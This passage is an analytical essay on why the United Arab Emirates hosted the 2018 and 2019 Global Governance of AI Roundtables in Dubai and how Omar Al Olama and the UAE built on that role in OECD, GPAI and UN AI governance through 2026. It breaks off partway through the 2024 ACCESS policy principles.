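# The UAE's sponsorship of the Global Governance of AI Roundtable as AI diplomacy

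## What was the roundtable, and what did the UAE do for it?

The Global Governance of AI Roundtable was a forum of invited experts who met in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to discuss how the world should govern artificial intelligence. It met twice, in February 2018 and February 2019, both times alongside the Emirati government's annual conference. The UAE's minister for AI hosted it, and The Future Society, a think tank then based at the Harvard Kennedy School, led the organising.

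The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The rulers choose the president, who is by custom the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the ruler of Dubai serves as prime minister. The country has no political parties, and the Federal National Council, its nearest equivalent to a parliament, is mostly advisory. A minister with the prime minister's backing can therefore launch an international forum very quickly, as happened with the roundtable.

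The annual conference is the World Governments Summit (the Dubai summit), called the World Government Summit at the time of the roundtable. It has run since 2013, according to the UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), and brings heads of government, officials and executives to Dubai to discuss the future of government. Emirates 24/7 (2019), a Dubai news site, expected more than 4,000 participants from 140 countries at the 2019 summit.

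The UAE government hosted the roundtable through its AI Office, the office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The UAE created the post in October 2017 and gave it to Omar Al Olama, the world's first AI minister, according to the Milken Institute's *His Excellency Omar Sultan Al Olama*. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* also lists him as managing director of the larger Dubai summit, a job in the Prime Minister's Office.

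The Future Society is an American non-profit that studies how to govern new technologies, especially AI. Nicolas Miailhe was its president in 2018. It did its AI work through a programme called the AI Initiative, which Miailhe had co-founded with Cyrus Hodes. Hodes also played an important part in the roundtable.

### The 2018 edition

The first roundtable took place on Saturday 10 February 2018, less than four months after the minister's appointment. It lasted a day and was closed to the public. Sources disagree on how many people came. Futurism, a technology news site that had exclusive access, reported more than 50. The organisers' press release, The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), gave "almost 100", from over 20 countries. When The Future Society later proposed a panel to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations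 meeting on internet policy, it put the figure at "over 100".

The guests came from government, industry, universities and non-profits, and included philosophers, economists, lawyers and physicians as well as technologists. Some of the work took place in committees, including one on AI in the law chaired by Nicolas Economou, who ran the legal technology company H5. Participants also debated the use of AI in transport, healthcare, energy and finance. One session on rules for AI opened with a panellist implying that human values are universal.

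The organisers left that question open in their summary report of the day. The report's main findings survive in a digest, which the organisers included in their briefing for participants months before the second edition met. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecoms regulator, attached the digest to his account of the trip. The questions in it include how many values the whole world should uphold, which values those should be, and who has the legitimacy to make rules on behalf of everyone.

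Instead of giving an answer, the report proposed a framework with four layers. The top layer is a few central values, such as equality in fundamental rights and dignity. The next layers are general ethical principles, then public policy in the form of norms and legislation, and finally the standards, codes of practice and technical controls used for implementation. The scheme is attractive because countries might agree on the top layer and still differ on laws and standards. But it is weak where the hard disagreements tend to arise, in the lower layers, when somebody has to decide what dignity requires of a particular system.

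The report's other findings were more practical. It held that some level of human control is essential, but that the right amount varies with the type of AI system and will change over time. It also said governments should measure AI's effects in terms that non-specialists can follow, and should count citizens' well-being as well as economic output. The policy tools it favoured included regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of a new technology under relaxed rules), exchanges through which people could control the use of their data, and government-sponsored scientific evaluations of AI systems. The last idea has held up best, as Britain and the United States both set up public institutes to test AI models from late 2023, though for their own reasons.

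The report listed education, public trust, privacy, algorithmic bias and the competence of the people who operate AI as topics for further study. All of this is sensible, but little of it is specific enough for a government to adopt as it stands. The organisers seem to have agreed, since their stated aim for the second year was to produce more "implementable and practical" solutions.

### The 2019 edition

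The second roundtable, on Sunday 10 February 2019, was much larger and better prepared. The World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* put attendance at 250. Emerj, an AI research firm whose chief executive attended, named the IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also writes technical standards) as an organiser alongside The Future Society.

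Preparation was to begin in October 2018 with a welcome call. The organisers drafted background papers on the main topics and planned two rounds of calls for each. In the first round, experts would comment on the papers and pick out the most pressing questions; in the second, they would get ready for the day itself. There were fourteen expert groups under four headings, and each participant chose one group under each heading:

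- **The rise of AI and its governance:** current technology and where it is heading; geopolitics; "agile" governance by many kinds of stakeholder; AI systems whose workings people can interpret.
- **Governance in different contexts:** the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across intellectual work of every kind; governments' own capacity; adoption in developing countries; courts and legal practice.
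- **International cooperation:** shared pools of data and AI; the International Panel on AI that France and Canada were then promoting; AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- **Effects on society:** safety and cybersecurity; economic and social change; trust, and the stories people tell about AI.

It was unusual for a government to host a group on governing AGI in early 2019, when most official discussion of AI was about privacy, bias and jobs. *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) gives some idea of what the group discussed. Marek Havrda, policy director at GoodAI, a Czech company working on general AI, chaired a subcommittee on gradual economic and social change. His takeaways included a call to build AGI through a joint effort, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, so that the best researchers could work together under tight security.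 In parallel, governments and others would negotiate how to share the benefits, perhaps through a separate body. He also thought that experts understood the immediate and existential risks reasonably well but had neglected those in between.

Havrda's own subcommittee dealt with automation, and its ideas were more concrete. Regulators could require a human in the loop for some personal services, for consumer safety. They could tax companies on how much attention users give their products, on the reasoning that attention is scarce and a tax would push firms to offer more value for it. Or they could let a company deduct an investment from its taxes at once, instead of over many years, if it had a clear plan for its staff. These proposals came from a day's conversation, and Havrda does not present them as the roundtable's position.

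Juárez Mojica sat at four other tables. At one, on standards, participants compared having an authority define the standard with having researchers and industry develop it for the authority to adopt. At another, on government use of AI, he suggested smart cameras to improve security in cities. Participants at the third discussed education and the risk that poorer countries would miss out. At the fourth, on infrastructure for civilian drones, he proposed that operators pay for flight licences much as telecoms companies pay for radio spectrum. Standards, education and drones were not among the fourteen topics in the organisers' briefing, so the programme had evidently changed by February.

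### What "sponsorship" meant

The organisers described the UAE's role in the first edition differently in two documents. In the press release, the roundtable took place "under the auspices" of the minister, and The Future Society's AI Initiative "was invited to contribute". According to the more direct account in the proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, the minister "commissioned" the roundtable, and The Future Society led its organisation and delivered a report and an action plan to him at the end. This account makes The Future Society's relationship with the minister sound like a consultant's with a client. The host government was also the first to receive the findings, even if other countries were meant to use them too.

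The UAE government visibly supplied a place at the Dubai summit, a minister's name on the invitation and the time of at least one official. It was the roundtable's sponsor in the sense that it commissioned and hosted the event. It very probably paid for much of it as well, since a commission normally involves a fee and a summit on this scale often pays for its speakers' flights and hotels. But neither the press release nor the proposal gives a sum or names who paid. Even Juárez Mojica, a public official reporting to his own board on a trip abroad, leaves out who covered the cost. The organisers' public record therefore doesn't show how much the UAE paid or whether that included the participants' travel.

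The official was Cyrus Hodes. In the press release of February 2018, he appears as director of the AI Initiative and praises the "visionary leadership" of the UAE and its minister. A biographical note from that September, *Cyrus Hodes* (2018), describes him as an adviser to the minister at the Prime Minister's Office, responsible for work on the international governance of AI, and refers to his role at the AI Initiative as a past one. The Future Society's proposal to the Internet Governance Forum accordingly lists him as a speaker under "Government", on a panel that his former colleagues were organising.

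It is unclear from the dates whether Hodes ever held both roles at once. According to Stanford HAI's *Cyrus Hodes*, he convened the roundtable for two years while he was the minister's adviser, which would put him on the government's side for the first edition too. A staff profile at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, a public policy school in Dubai, also has him leading the "Roundtables", plural, from the Prime Minister's Office. An undated Foresight Institute biography calls him a senior adviser to The Future Society. The later profiles may merge two jobs, but there is no real doubt that a co-founder of the organiser's AI programme was working for the host for the 2019 edition.

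Nobody hid this, and people often move between think tanks and governments. But it is a reason not to treat The Future Society as an outside party that simply chose Dubai, or its praise for the host as independent.

### The OECD expert group and the other meetings of February 2019

The 2019 roundtable was one of several AI meetings that week. The most consequential was held by an expert group from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD had decided in May 2018 to convene the group to draft principles for trustworthy AI. Known as AIGO, it had more than 50 members from governments, companies, unions, universities and civil society. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records four meetings of the group: two in Paris in the autumn of 2018, one at the Massachusetts Institute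 of Technology in January 2019, and the last in Dubai.

The Dubai meeting took up 8 February and the morning of the 9th. Juárez Mojica, who was a member, says the group reviewed the whole text thoroughly and then approved it in general terms. He also helped to lead a subgroup that had to define artificial intelligence in a way that was technically sound, clear to lay readers and flexible enough to last. The subgroup finished its proposal in Dubai, with explanatory diagrams. The OECD revised the definition in its text in November 2023, and the European Union then used the revised version in its AI Act, as the OECD (2024) reported to its ministers.

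Other groups held meetings on the same days. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, met with the IEEE on 8 February to discuss teaching ethics to engineers. The Council on Extended Intelligence, an IEEE body, met on the afternoon of the 9th.

Also on the 9th, the UAE held a session on a "global data commons", a pool of data that AI developers in rich and poor countries could share, particularly for work on the Sustainable Development Goals. Participants discussed about 35 position papers. Emirates 24/7's claim that the UAE had "led the development" of a data-sharing platform is overstated, because most of the same article explains why no such commons existed. Companies and governments kept their data in incompatible systems, good data was hard to access, and the legal questions were unsettled. The article seems to describe a discussion of a platform that had yet to be built.

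After the Dubai meeting, an OECD committee turned the experts' document into a draft Recommendation and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, and in June the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The UAE was not one of the first adopters. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which carries the OECD's announcement, lists them as the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

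The UAE could have joined later, since the Recommendation is open to non-members. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere make a political commitment to do their best to follow them, and this one includes human rights and democratic values. By December 2023 eight non-members had adhered, including Egypt and Singapore, but the UAE had not. Saudi Arabia adhered in 2025, becoming one of ten non-members to do so, according to the Saudi Gazette.

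It is less clear whether the UAE has joined since. When the UAE signed a new cooperation agreement with the OECD at the Dubai summit in February 2026, the OECD (2026) noted that the country adhered to four OECD legal instruments but didn't name them. An OECD overview of the principles puts the number of adherents at 47, also without naming them. The UAE may be one of them, but there is no positive evidence that it is.

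The UAE hosted the expert group's last meeting and gave its members access to some 250 other specialists over the same few days. This was useful to a group seeking broad support for a text. But the experts had already met three times elsewhere, and the OECD was responsible for the mandate and the later drafting, so the principles would very likely have succeeded without a meeting in Dubai. The OECD's 2020 copy of the Recommendation listed all four meetings with their locations, whereas the 2026 copy gives only the number of meetings.

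### The end of the series

In their briefing for the second edition, the organisers called for "an annual convening" and hoped to make the roundtable the world's authoritative forum on AI governance. There appears to have been no third edition, since The Future Society's later description of its work lists the roundtable only "in 2018 and 2019". It is unclear why the series stopped. It is also unclear whether a report on the second edition ever came out, which is a pity, because fourteen groups with background papers should have produced much more than the single day in 2018 did.

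The UAE and The Future Society, the roundtable's host and organiser, continued to hold AI round tables separately. The UAE held another at the Dubai summit some years later, attended by ministers and technology executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Future Society focused on the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a series it runs with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. Its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports on the seventh edition, which drew 140 people to London in December 2025.

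## Why did the UAE back it?

The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* is the fullest evidence of the UAE's reasons. It aims to make the UAE one of the world's leading countries in AI by 2031. Al Olama signed the foreword, and one chapter covers the roundtable by name. The strategy is partly promotional, so it is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what it had achieved. It is also the closest thing to a foreign policy on AI from those years. A separate policy came only in October 2024, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024).

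The strategy has eight objectives:

1. Build a reputation as a destination for AI.
2. Use AI to make priority sectors, such as energy, transport and tourism, more competitive.
3. Develop a "fertile ecosystem" for AI companies.
4. Adopt AI in government services.
5. Attract and train talent.
6. Bring in world-leading research.
7. Provide data and infrastructure, so that companies can test AI in the country.
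8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

The roundtable comes under Objective 8, but the government set out its hopes for AI conferences in general under Objective 1.

### Reputation and governance in the strategy

Objective 1 is about competition for scarce AI talent and investment. The UAE government saw Boston, London, Beijing, Shenzhen and Toronto as rivals, and thought it needed a brand, which it called "UAI", to stand out. The brand consisted of a marketing campaign, with Singapore's "Smart Nation" as the example, and a certificate for safe, efficient and ethical AI, the "UAI Seal of Approval", with separate levels for public bodies, private companies, institutions and products. The combination is odd because the same government would be advertising the country's AI companies and vouching for their ethics.

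Directly after discussing the seal, the government wrote that the UAE "is aiming to host key international conferences and forums on AI", which would make the country a hub for experts and entrepreneurs and then the region's centre for AI start-ups. It did not explain how the conferences would produce the start-ups. It accepted that a brand would not be enough, and wrote that Objective 1 "relies heavily on achieving the other seven".

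Under Objective 8, a council with members from all seven emirates would review the country's approach to data, ethics and cybersecurity. The objective also included plans for two international initiatives, a second roundtable and an intergovernmental panel on AI that the government called a "natural evolution" of the roundtable.

For the second roundtable, the AI Office was choosing experts and themes with UNESCO, the OECD, the IEEE and the Council on Extended Intelligence. The working groups would then present their results to a panel of digital ministers from around the world. The organisers' briefing, attached to Juárez Mojica's report, describes one day of expert committees and another run by the IEEE, but no ministerial panel.

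The government thought it could contribute practical experience that other participants in these debates lacked. It planned to run AI pilots, develop guidelines from them, and promote those guidelines to other countries. This is a sensible idea for a state that owns many of its largest companies and can quickly test rules on them. But most of the pilots seem not to have started when the first roundtable met.

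### The order of events

The AI strategy that the UAE announced in 2017 was only an outline, though the strategy is often dated to that year. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced it on 16 October 2017 (Khaleej Times, *The UAE seeks to be a major hub for developing AI techniques*, 2017), and Al Olama was appointed three days later. The OECD's policy database entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), describes the October announcement as the "vision" of the strategy. The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* lists the 2017 version's five themes, none of which is an international forum: an AI council, workshops and visits for government bodies, staff training, AI in public services, and a law on the safe use of AI.

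The government announced some key elements of the strategy at the Dubai summit of February 2018, alongside the first roundtable. The detailed text is undated but must be later, because it refers in the past tense to the launch of a medical AI pilot at the UN World Data Forum, held in Dubai in late October 2018. It also treats the roundtable of February 2019 as still to come, so the government probably finished it between those two events. The Cabinet adopted the strategy in April 2019, according to Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019), by which time both roundtables were over.

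The strategy set out plans for the second roundtable but was written after the first, so the government could have settled on its reasons for backing the first after seeing that it had gone well.

There is less evidence from before February 2018, but it also suggests that the UAE wanted a part in international rule-making before it had a roundtable. When Sheikh Mohammed announced the original outline, he said that the UAE sought to be "a major hub for developing AI techniques and legislation", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A month later, at a meeting of the World Economic Forum's expert councils in Dubai, the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, announced that the UAE would work with the Forum on "global protocols" for AI, according to the Forum's *Annual Meeting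 of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017).

### The roundtable's stated objectives

The organisers of the first edition aimed to produce policy recommendations and a roadmap for "ultimate adoption by nations around the world", as The Future Society put it in the press release. They did not single out the UAE among those nations.

The briefing for the second edition was more explicit about the host. It set three objectives:

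1. Gather information about AI technologies, their social and economic effects, and governance policies around the world.
2. Turn this into a governance framework, policy options and practical guidelines for use "by the UAE as a pioneer in the field of AI governance", and by other governments.
3. Serve as the world's authoritative forum for discussing AI governance and developing policies on it.

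Havrda listed the same three objectives in his public summary, five days after the event, but left out the words about the UAE. He was probably shortening a long sentence, rather than being tactful or reflecting a different message from the organisers to the public, because he also left out the words about other governments in the same clause.

The second and third objectives conflict. A ministry seeking guidelines for its own use needs a small group of advisers who know the country, while a forum seeking authority over a worldwide debate needs a large, varied membership and some distance from its host.

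### Weighing the motives

Expert advice is the best-documented motive. The briefing lists the UAE as a user of the results, and the first edition's report went to the minister. Al Olama needed the help, since he had what he called in the strategy "a new remit without pre-existing boundaries and constraints". But he could also get advice elsewhere. The World Economic Forum's council on AI and robotics had already agreed, at the meeting in November 2017, to advise the new ministry informally. The strategy also contains little sign that the government used the roundtable's advice. Its chapter on governance has two sentences on the first roundtable and includes none of the findings. The plan to test governance frameworks in industry pilots does resemble the regulatory sandboxes that the roundtable's report favoured, but the government may have arrived at it separately. If advice had been the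 main purpose, the strategy would probably include more of it.

The wish for a voice in international rules is almost as well documented, and it better explains why the UAE chose a global forum. Besides the statements of October and November 2017, the UAE aimed under Objective 8 to take "a leading role in the development of responsible AI" and to promote Emirati guidelines "on a global stage". In September 2019, Al Olama told Al-Monitor (2019) that the UAE did not need to be a follower in AI: "We need to take the lead." Such an ambition is usually explained by a small state's fear of living under rules written by larger ones. This is plausible, especially as the government noted the dominance of the United States and China in AI research, but it is an inference. In its own documents, the UAE expressed a desire to lead and did not name anyone whose rules it wanted to avoid.

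The UAE government itself gave reputation as a reason for hosting AI forums. It put reputation first in its own list and wrote that it wanted to host international AI forums to become known for AI. Applying that motive to the roundtable requires a small inference, because the roundtable was an international AI forum in Dubai but appears under governance rather than reputation. On the eve of the second edition, Emirates 24/7 was already describing the country as "a global driver of dialogue around AI ethics, investment and research".

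The UAE's desire for a good reputation in AI governance is hard to separate from its desire for a say in the rules. A country known for serious work on AI governance is more likely to be invited to the meetings where governments write the rules, and attending those meetings adds to its reputation. These two motives probably explain most of the decision to hold the roundtable at the Dubai summit, where thousands of officials could see it, rather than seek advice privately, which would have cost less.

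The economic case is weaker. The strategy's headline figure is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in added output, a rise of 26%. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the calculation assumes that every industry automates as fully as current technology allows. The government also quoted an estimate from the consultancy PwC, which used a different method and put AI's contribution at AED 353 billion by 2030. Either sum would justify a large effort to attract AI companies, but nearly all of the gain would come from using AI in industries such as finance, construction, mining and trade. A governance conference contributes to that very indirectly.

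The need for talent is a better explanation. By the UAE government's figures, full-time researchers made up 0.19% of the country's population, against 0.66% in Singapore, and the government admitted that the UAE had "not yet established a strong academic tradition". It planned to make up for this partly through a "Key Thinkers Program" that would bring leading AI specialists to the country for lectures, workshops and research projects. The roundtable also brought specialists to Dubai, and Futurism noted people from IBM, Facebook and Amazon at the first edition. Some in the government probably hoped that some of these specialists would come back to work or invest. This is an inference, as the organisers' stated objectives for the roundtable include neither recruitment nor investment.

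The remaining possible motive is concern about the risks of AI, which officials certainly expressed. Soon after his appointment, Al Olama told Cheddar, an American business news channel, that his top priority was discussing how governments should deal with AI and regulate it. He called Elon Musk's fears about the technology valid. Three days before the first roundtable, TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), which carried a report from the UAE's state news agency, introduced the event with warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking and the prospect of machines taking people's jobs.

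The government's strategy is calmer, and warns that AI policy discussions slide too easily into "implausible science fiction". The risk it describes in most detail is to jobs at home. Around 70% of working Emiratis had jobs in the public sector, and automation might affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis. This is a serious problem for a country with so few citizens. The roundtable's organisers also took longer-term dangers seriously, as their group on governing AGI shows. So the concern was probably real, and it is a good reason to want a forum on AI governance, but less of a reason to want it held in Dubai under the name of the UAE's own minister.

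### The proposed international panel

The intergovernmental panel is the best test of whether hosting could give the UAE a lasting place in AI governance. The idea came from France, where President Emmanuel Macron proposed an "IPCC for Artificial Intelligence" when he launched the French AI strategy on 29 March 2018, seven weeks after the first roundtable. The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments but has no power over their policies. According to the strategy, the UAE had "expressed a desire to work with France and other governments" on such a body, and the AI Office was working to create it.

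The UAE seems to have wanted a stronger body than France did. This body would help governments and companies understand AI and provide a framework for future regulation "in a more tangible and enforceable manner". The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published for what became the International Panel on AI was closer to the IPCC's. The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, share information and help to coordinate research, all on the basis of human rights.

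The UAE's claim that the panel evolved from the roundtable is also doubtful. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) traces the panel to a joint statement by Canada and France in June 2018 and to later G7 meetings, and does not mention Dubai. The second roundtable had an expert group on the panel, but France and Canada had already announced a mandate for it by then.

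In May 2019, three months after that roundtable, France and Canada published a draft declaration for members and named those who had expressed interest at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris: Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union. The UAE was not on the list, though it may still have been interested, since the list covers only one meeting. According to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI* (2019), members would pledge to protect democratic institutions, the rule of law and freedom of the press. Given its political system, the UAE could hardly have signed this without attracting comment.

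The panel finally took shape as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fourteen countries and the European Union founded on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The UAE was not a founder, but Singapore was, so a small state outside the G7 could join at the start.

The UAE did not join GPAI later either. When GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024, its 44 member countries were the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore, according to the OECD. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the head of the Saudi data and AI authority announced that his country was the first Arab member (Zawya, 2026). That makes 46 countries, which matches the number in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, so the UAE is not among them.

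It is unclear whether the UAE ever applied, or whether anyone discouraged it from applying. A national contact point added the strategy to the OECD's database in July 2025, five years after GPAI began without the UAE. The entry still describes the panel as the roundtable's "natural evolution" and lists it as the strategy's mechanism for coordination between governments.

The UAE did better with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body that is closer to Macron's original idea. Its 40 members include Tuka Alhanai, an expert from the UAE, according to Nukta's *UAE joins UN's independent AI scientific panel*. But the members serve as individuals, so the Emirati government does not have a seat.

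Hosting the roundtable was not enough to get the UAE into the partnership it had wanted to help found. New members of GPAI must adhere to the OECD's AI principles, take an active part in responsible AI grounded in human rights, and win the consensus of existing members, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. Saudi Arabia, also a monarchy without political parties, adhered to the principles in 2025 and was a member within about a year, so the UAE's political system was not an absolute bar, at least by 2026. Inviting the people who write such a body's rules may win a host some goodwill, but the host must still make the formal commitments that membership requires.

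## How did the UAE and Omar Al Olama build on the role of host?

After the roundtable ended, the UAE continued to host and join talks on AI governance. In 2024 it held a smaller roundtable at the Dubai summit and adopted a foreign policy on AI. It then took formal roles in talks run by others, and it is due to host the AI Summit in 2028. Al Olama represented the country in much of this work, and during those years his public statements about AI became much less alarmed.

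### Al Olama's offices

Al Olama has added several jobs to his original post as AI minister. The government extended his title in July 2020 to cover the digital economy and remote work, according to a World Economic Forum profile. In 2023 it made him director general of the Prime Minister's Office and the office of Dubai's crown prince. The same profile lists him as vice chair of the Dubai summit, deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation and chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy.

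These posts make him an effective host, because he can invite a guest to Dubai and then have the Prime Minister's Office follow up. The UAE's main spokesman on AI rules is therefore also responsible for promoting the digital economy.

In late 2026, Al Olama still held his two most relevant posts, minister of state for AI and vice chair of the Dubai summit. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) gave him both titles on 29 September in *القمة العالمية للحكومات ترسخ شراكاتها الاستراتيجية*, and the Emirati press gave his full ministerial title in October. Neither report mentions the two director-general posts, so it is unclear whether he still holds them.

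Al Olama is no longer the UAE's only senior figure in AI. Sheikh Mohammed launched a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026 to lead national work on AI, data and digital government, as Ata (2026) reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. It is unclear how the authority will divide the work with the AI Office.

Al Olama's most important appointment abroad was to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General set up in October 2023 to propose how the world should govern AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including the two co-chairs. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was in the audience when Al Olama opened the first roundtable.

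### Did his views change?

According to Futurism, Al Olama warned in his opening speech in February 2018 that the last threat this serious had led to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that this time the stakes were higher. The comparison is odd for a meeting on governance, since the United States dealt with that dangerous technology by building it first. But the participants' conclusions were partly similar. They thought banned research would move to hidden places, so governments should reward the safest and most useful work and invest heavily in AI themselves to keep up with companies.

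Five years later he dismissed the debate he had helped to start. He called the global discussion of AI governance "a non-starter" in an onstage interview at the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. "You cannot govern AI," he said, but governments could govern "the use cases". The foundation's account dates the event to 11 and 12 October without giving a year, but it mentions that Time magazine had recently named him among the 100 most influential people in AI. Time first published that list in September 2023, so the remark almost certainly dates from October 2023.

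Al Olama evidently objected to regulating the technology itself, not to governments meeting to discuss it. In the same interview, he urged countries to reach a consensus on AI governance sooner than they had on climate change. Climate was an obvious example because the UAE was about to host that year's UN climate conference. Governments had signed the UN's climate convention in 1992 but took until 2015 to conclude the Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets itself a target. Within weeks of the interview, Al Olama joined the UN advisory body, and the UAE signed the declaration of the first AI Summit at Bletchley Park.

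The climate comparison supports acting quickly on AI, but it is a poor argument for governing AI by how it is used. Climate agreements deal with emissions, whether a hospital or a casino produces them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a limit on computing power or on the most capable models, the kind of rule Al Olama thought unworkable.

His preference for governing how AI is used has considerable advantages. The same model can tutor a child or write a fraudulent email, and banks and hospitals already have regulators who understand the harms in their own fields. The approach is weakest when the danger arises before any particular use. A developer can lose control of a system during testing, or publish a model that thousands of strangers then adapt, and no sectoral regulator is well placed to prevent either.

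He made a similar argument to the UN in July 2026, calling for a move from regulating technology to governing its "impact and outcomes", according to Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026). In interviews in October 2026, he told CNBC that the UAE would not slow down on AI and that its attitude was "cautious optimism", as Al Bayan reported in *عمر العلماء* (2026). Asked about recent leaks and breaches at AI labs, he said that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do, and he ruled out scenarios of outright destruction.

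In the same interview he complained that technology companies call themselves "labs", which makes them sound like non-profits working for the public good. He said they are businesses seeking revenue, and the real question is how to hold them accountable. This goes further than his 2023 position, because a rule that makes developers answer for their products applies to more than users.

Al Olama was also firmer about weapons than about anything else. In *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*, Christou (2026) reported his view that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems. The same day, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Omar Al Olama* his view that AI must earn trust, through oversight matched to the risk, before anyone gives it wider powers to make decisions.

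His estimate of the danger is much lower than it was in 2018, while his opposition to halting research seems fairly steady. The audience may explain part of the difference. In 2018 he was speaking to people such as Tallinn and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both known for their warnings about advanced AI, and in 2026 to viewers of a business channel. By then his government had also staked much more on AI. It is hard to tell from public remarks how much his views changed, rather than just his message.

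### The 2024 round table

At the Dubai summit in February 2024, Al Olama hosted a discussion on responsible AI that was much smaller than the 2019 roundtable and had more famous guests. The World Governments Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable* lists 35 speakers, including Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia; and Alexander Karp, head of the data analysis company Palantir. Amazon, Microsoft and Bloomberg also sent senior staff. Ministers came from Egypt, Colombia and Mauritania, and the United States sent the director of its patent office.

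The 2024 guest list shows how far the emphasis had moved towards business. Company staff also attended in 2018, but alongside philosophers, OECD representatives and researchers worried about AI's long-term risks. In his foreword to the white paper on the 2024 event, Al Olama wrote that people from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took part, but none of the 33 delegates named in the paper is listed with an NGO affiliation.

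The AI Office published the white paper in January 2025, almost a year after the discussion. Its main recommendations were:

- Develop a global ethical code for AI, with input from bodies such as the UN, UNESCO, the G20 and the World Economic Forum.
- Regulate how people use AI, and not the data and methods that go into building it.
- Rely on existing regulators and laws where possible, and avoid legislating against low or non-existent risks.
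- Make AI open source "wherever and whenever possible".
- Teach governments and the public about AI, and extend training data to all the world's languages and cultures.

The delegates argued for regulating uses partly on technical grounds. They wanted to trace an AI system's decision back to the data behind it, but accepted that current language models do not allow this. A model selects each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and if a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way. The delegates therefore thought that rules on inputs would be hard to apply, and that open-source models offered as much transparency as could be expected.

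They supported this with the example of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet and has become reliable without strict regulation. The analogy is limited because a programmer can read the Linux code and find the line that causes a fault, whereas the delegates had just agreed that nobody can do this with a language model. Open models do let outsiders test and adapt them, which matters a great deal to countries whose languages the large companies neglect. One delegate made this point about Estonian, which has about a million speakers.

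The recommendation also suited several of the delegates. Meta was releasing its models openly at the time, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, whose chief executive was another delegate, had done the same with its Falcon models. A panel with more critics of open release would probably have said more about the risk of misuse, though the delegates' interests don't make the advice wrong.

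According to the UAE government, the delegates consistently said that there was nothing to fear from AI because it had a limited ability to deal with the real world. They thought that current language models could not reason or plan and that reliable systems would need a new architecture, perhaps within five years. That judgement now looks wrong. By July 2026 the UAE itself was preparing to bring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, into half of government operations within two years, which would make little sense if the technology could not plan.

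The 2024 event was separate from the roundtables of 2018 and 2019. It had a different name and format, The Future Society does not appear among its organisers, and the white paper does not mention the earlier meetings. But the AI Office hosted each time, and some of the conclusions are similar. The 2024 ethical code resembles the central values at the top of the 2018 framework, and both leave the details to national laws. In the white paper, the AI Office also recorded the delegates' view that the UAE was an "ideal convening entity" for a global consensus. This is weak evidence of what other governments thought, because the delegates were the UAE's guests and the office wrote the paper.

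### The UAE Position on AI Policy

The Emirati government set out its foreign policy on AI in the UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), which it completed in September 2024 and the Cabinet approved in October. The short text has six principles, whose initials spell ACCESS:

- **Advancement:** develop AI tools in the UAE and bring them into sectors such as health, finance, transport and farming.
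- **Collaboration:** work with other countries on research, standards and the exchange of expertise.
- **Community:** spread access to AI fairly across society.
- **Ethics:** follow the UAE's existing guidelines on matters such as bias, accountability and privacy.
- **Sustainability:** use AI for environmental goals, and help to shape international standards on its energy use.
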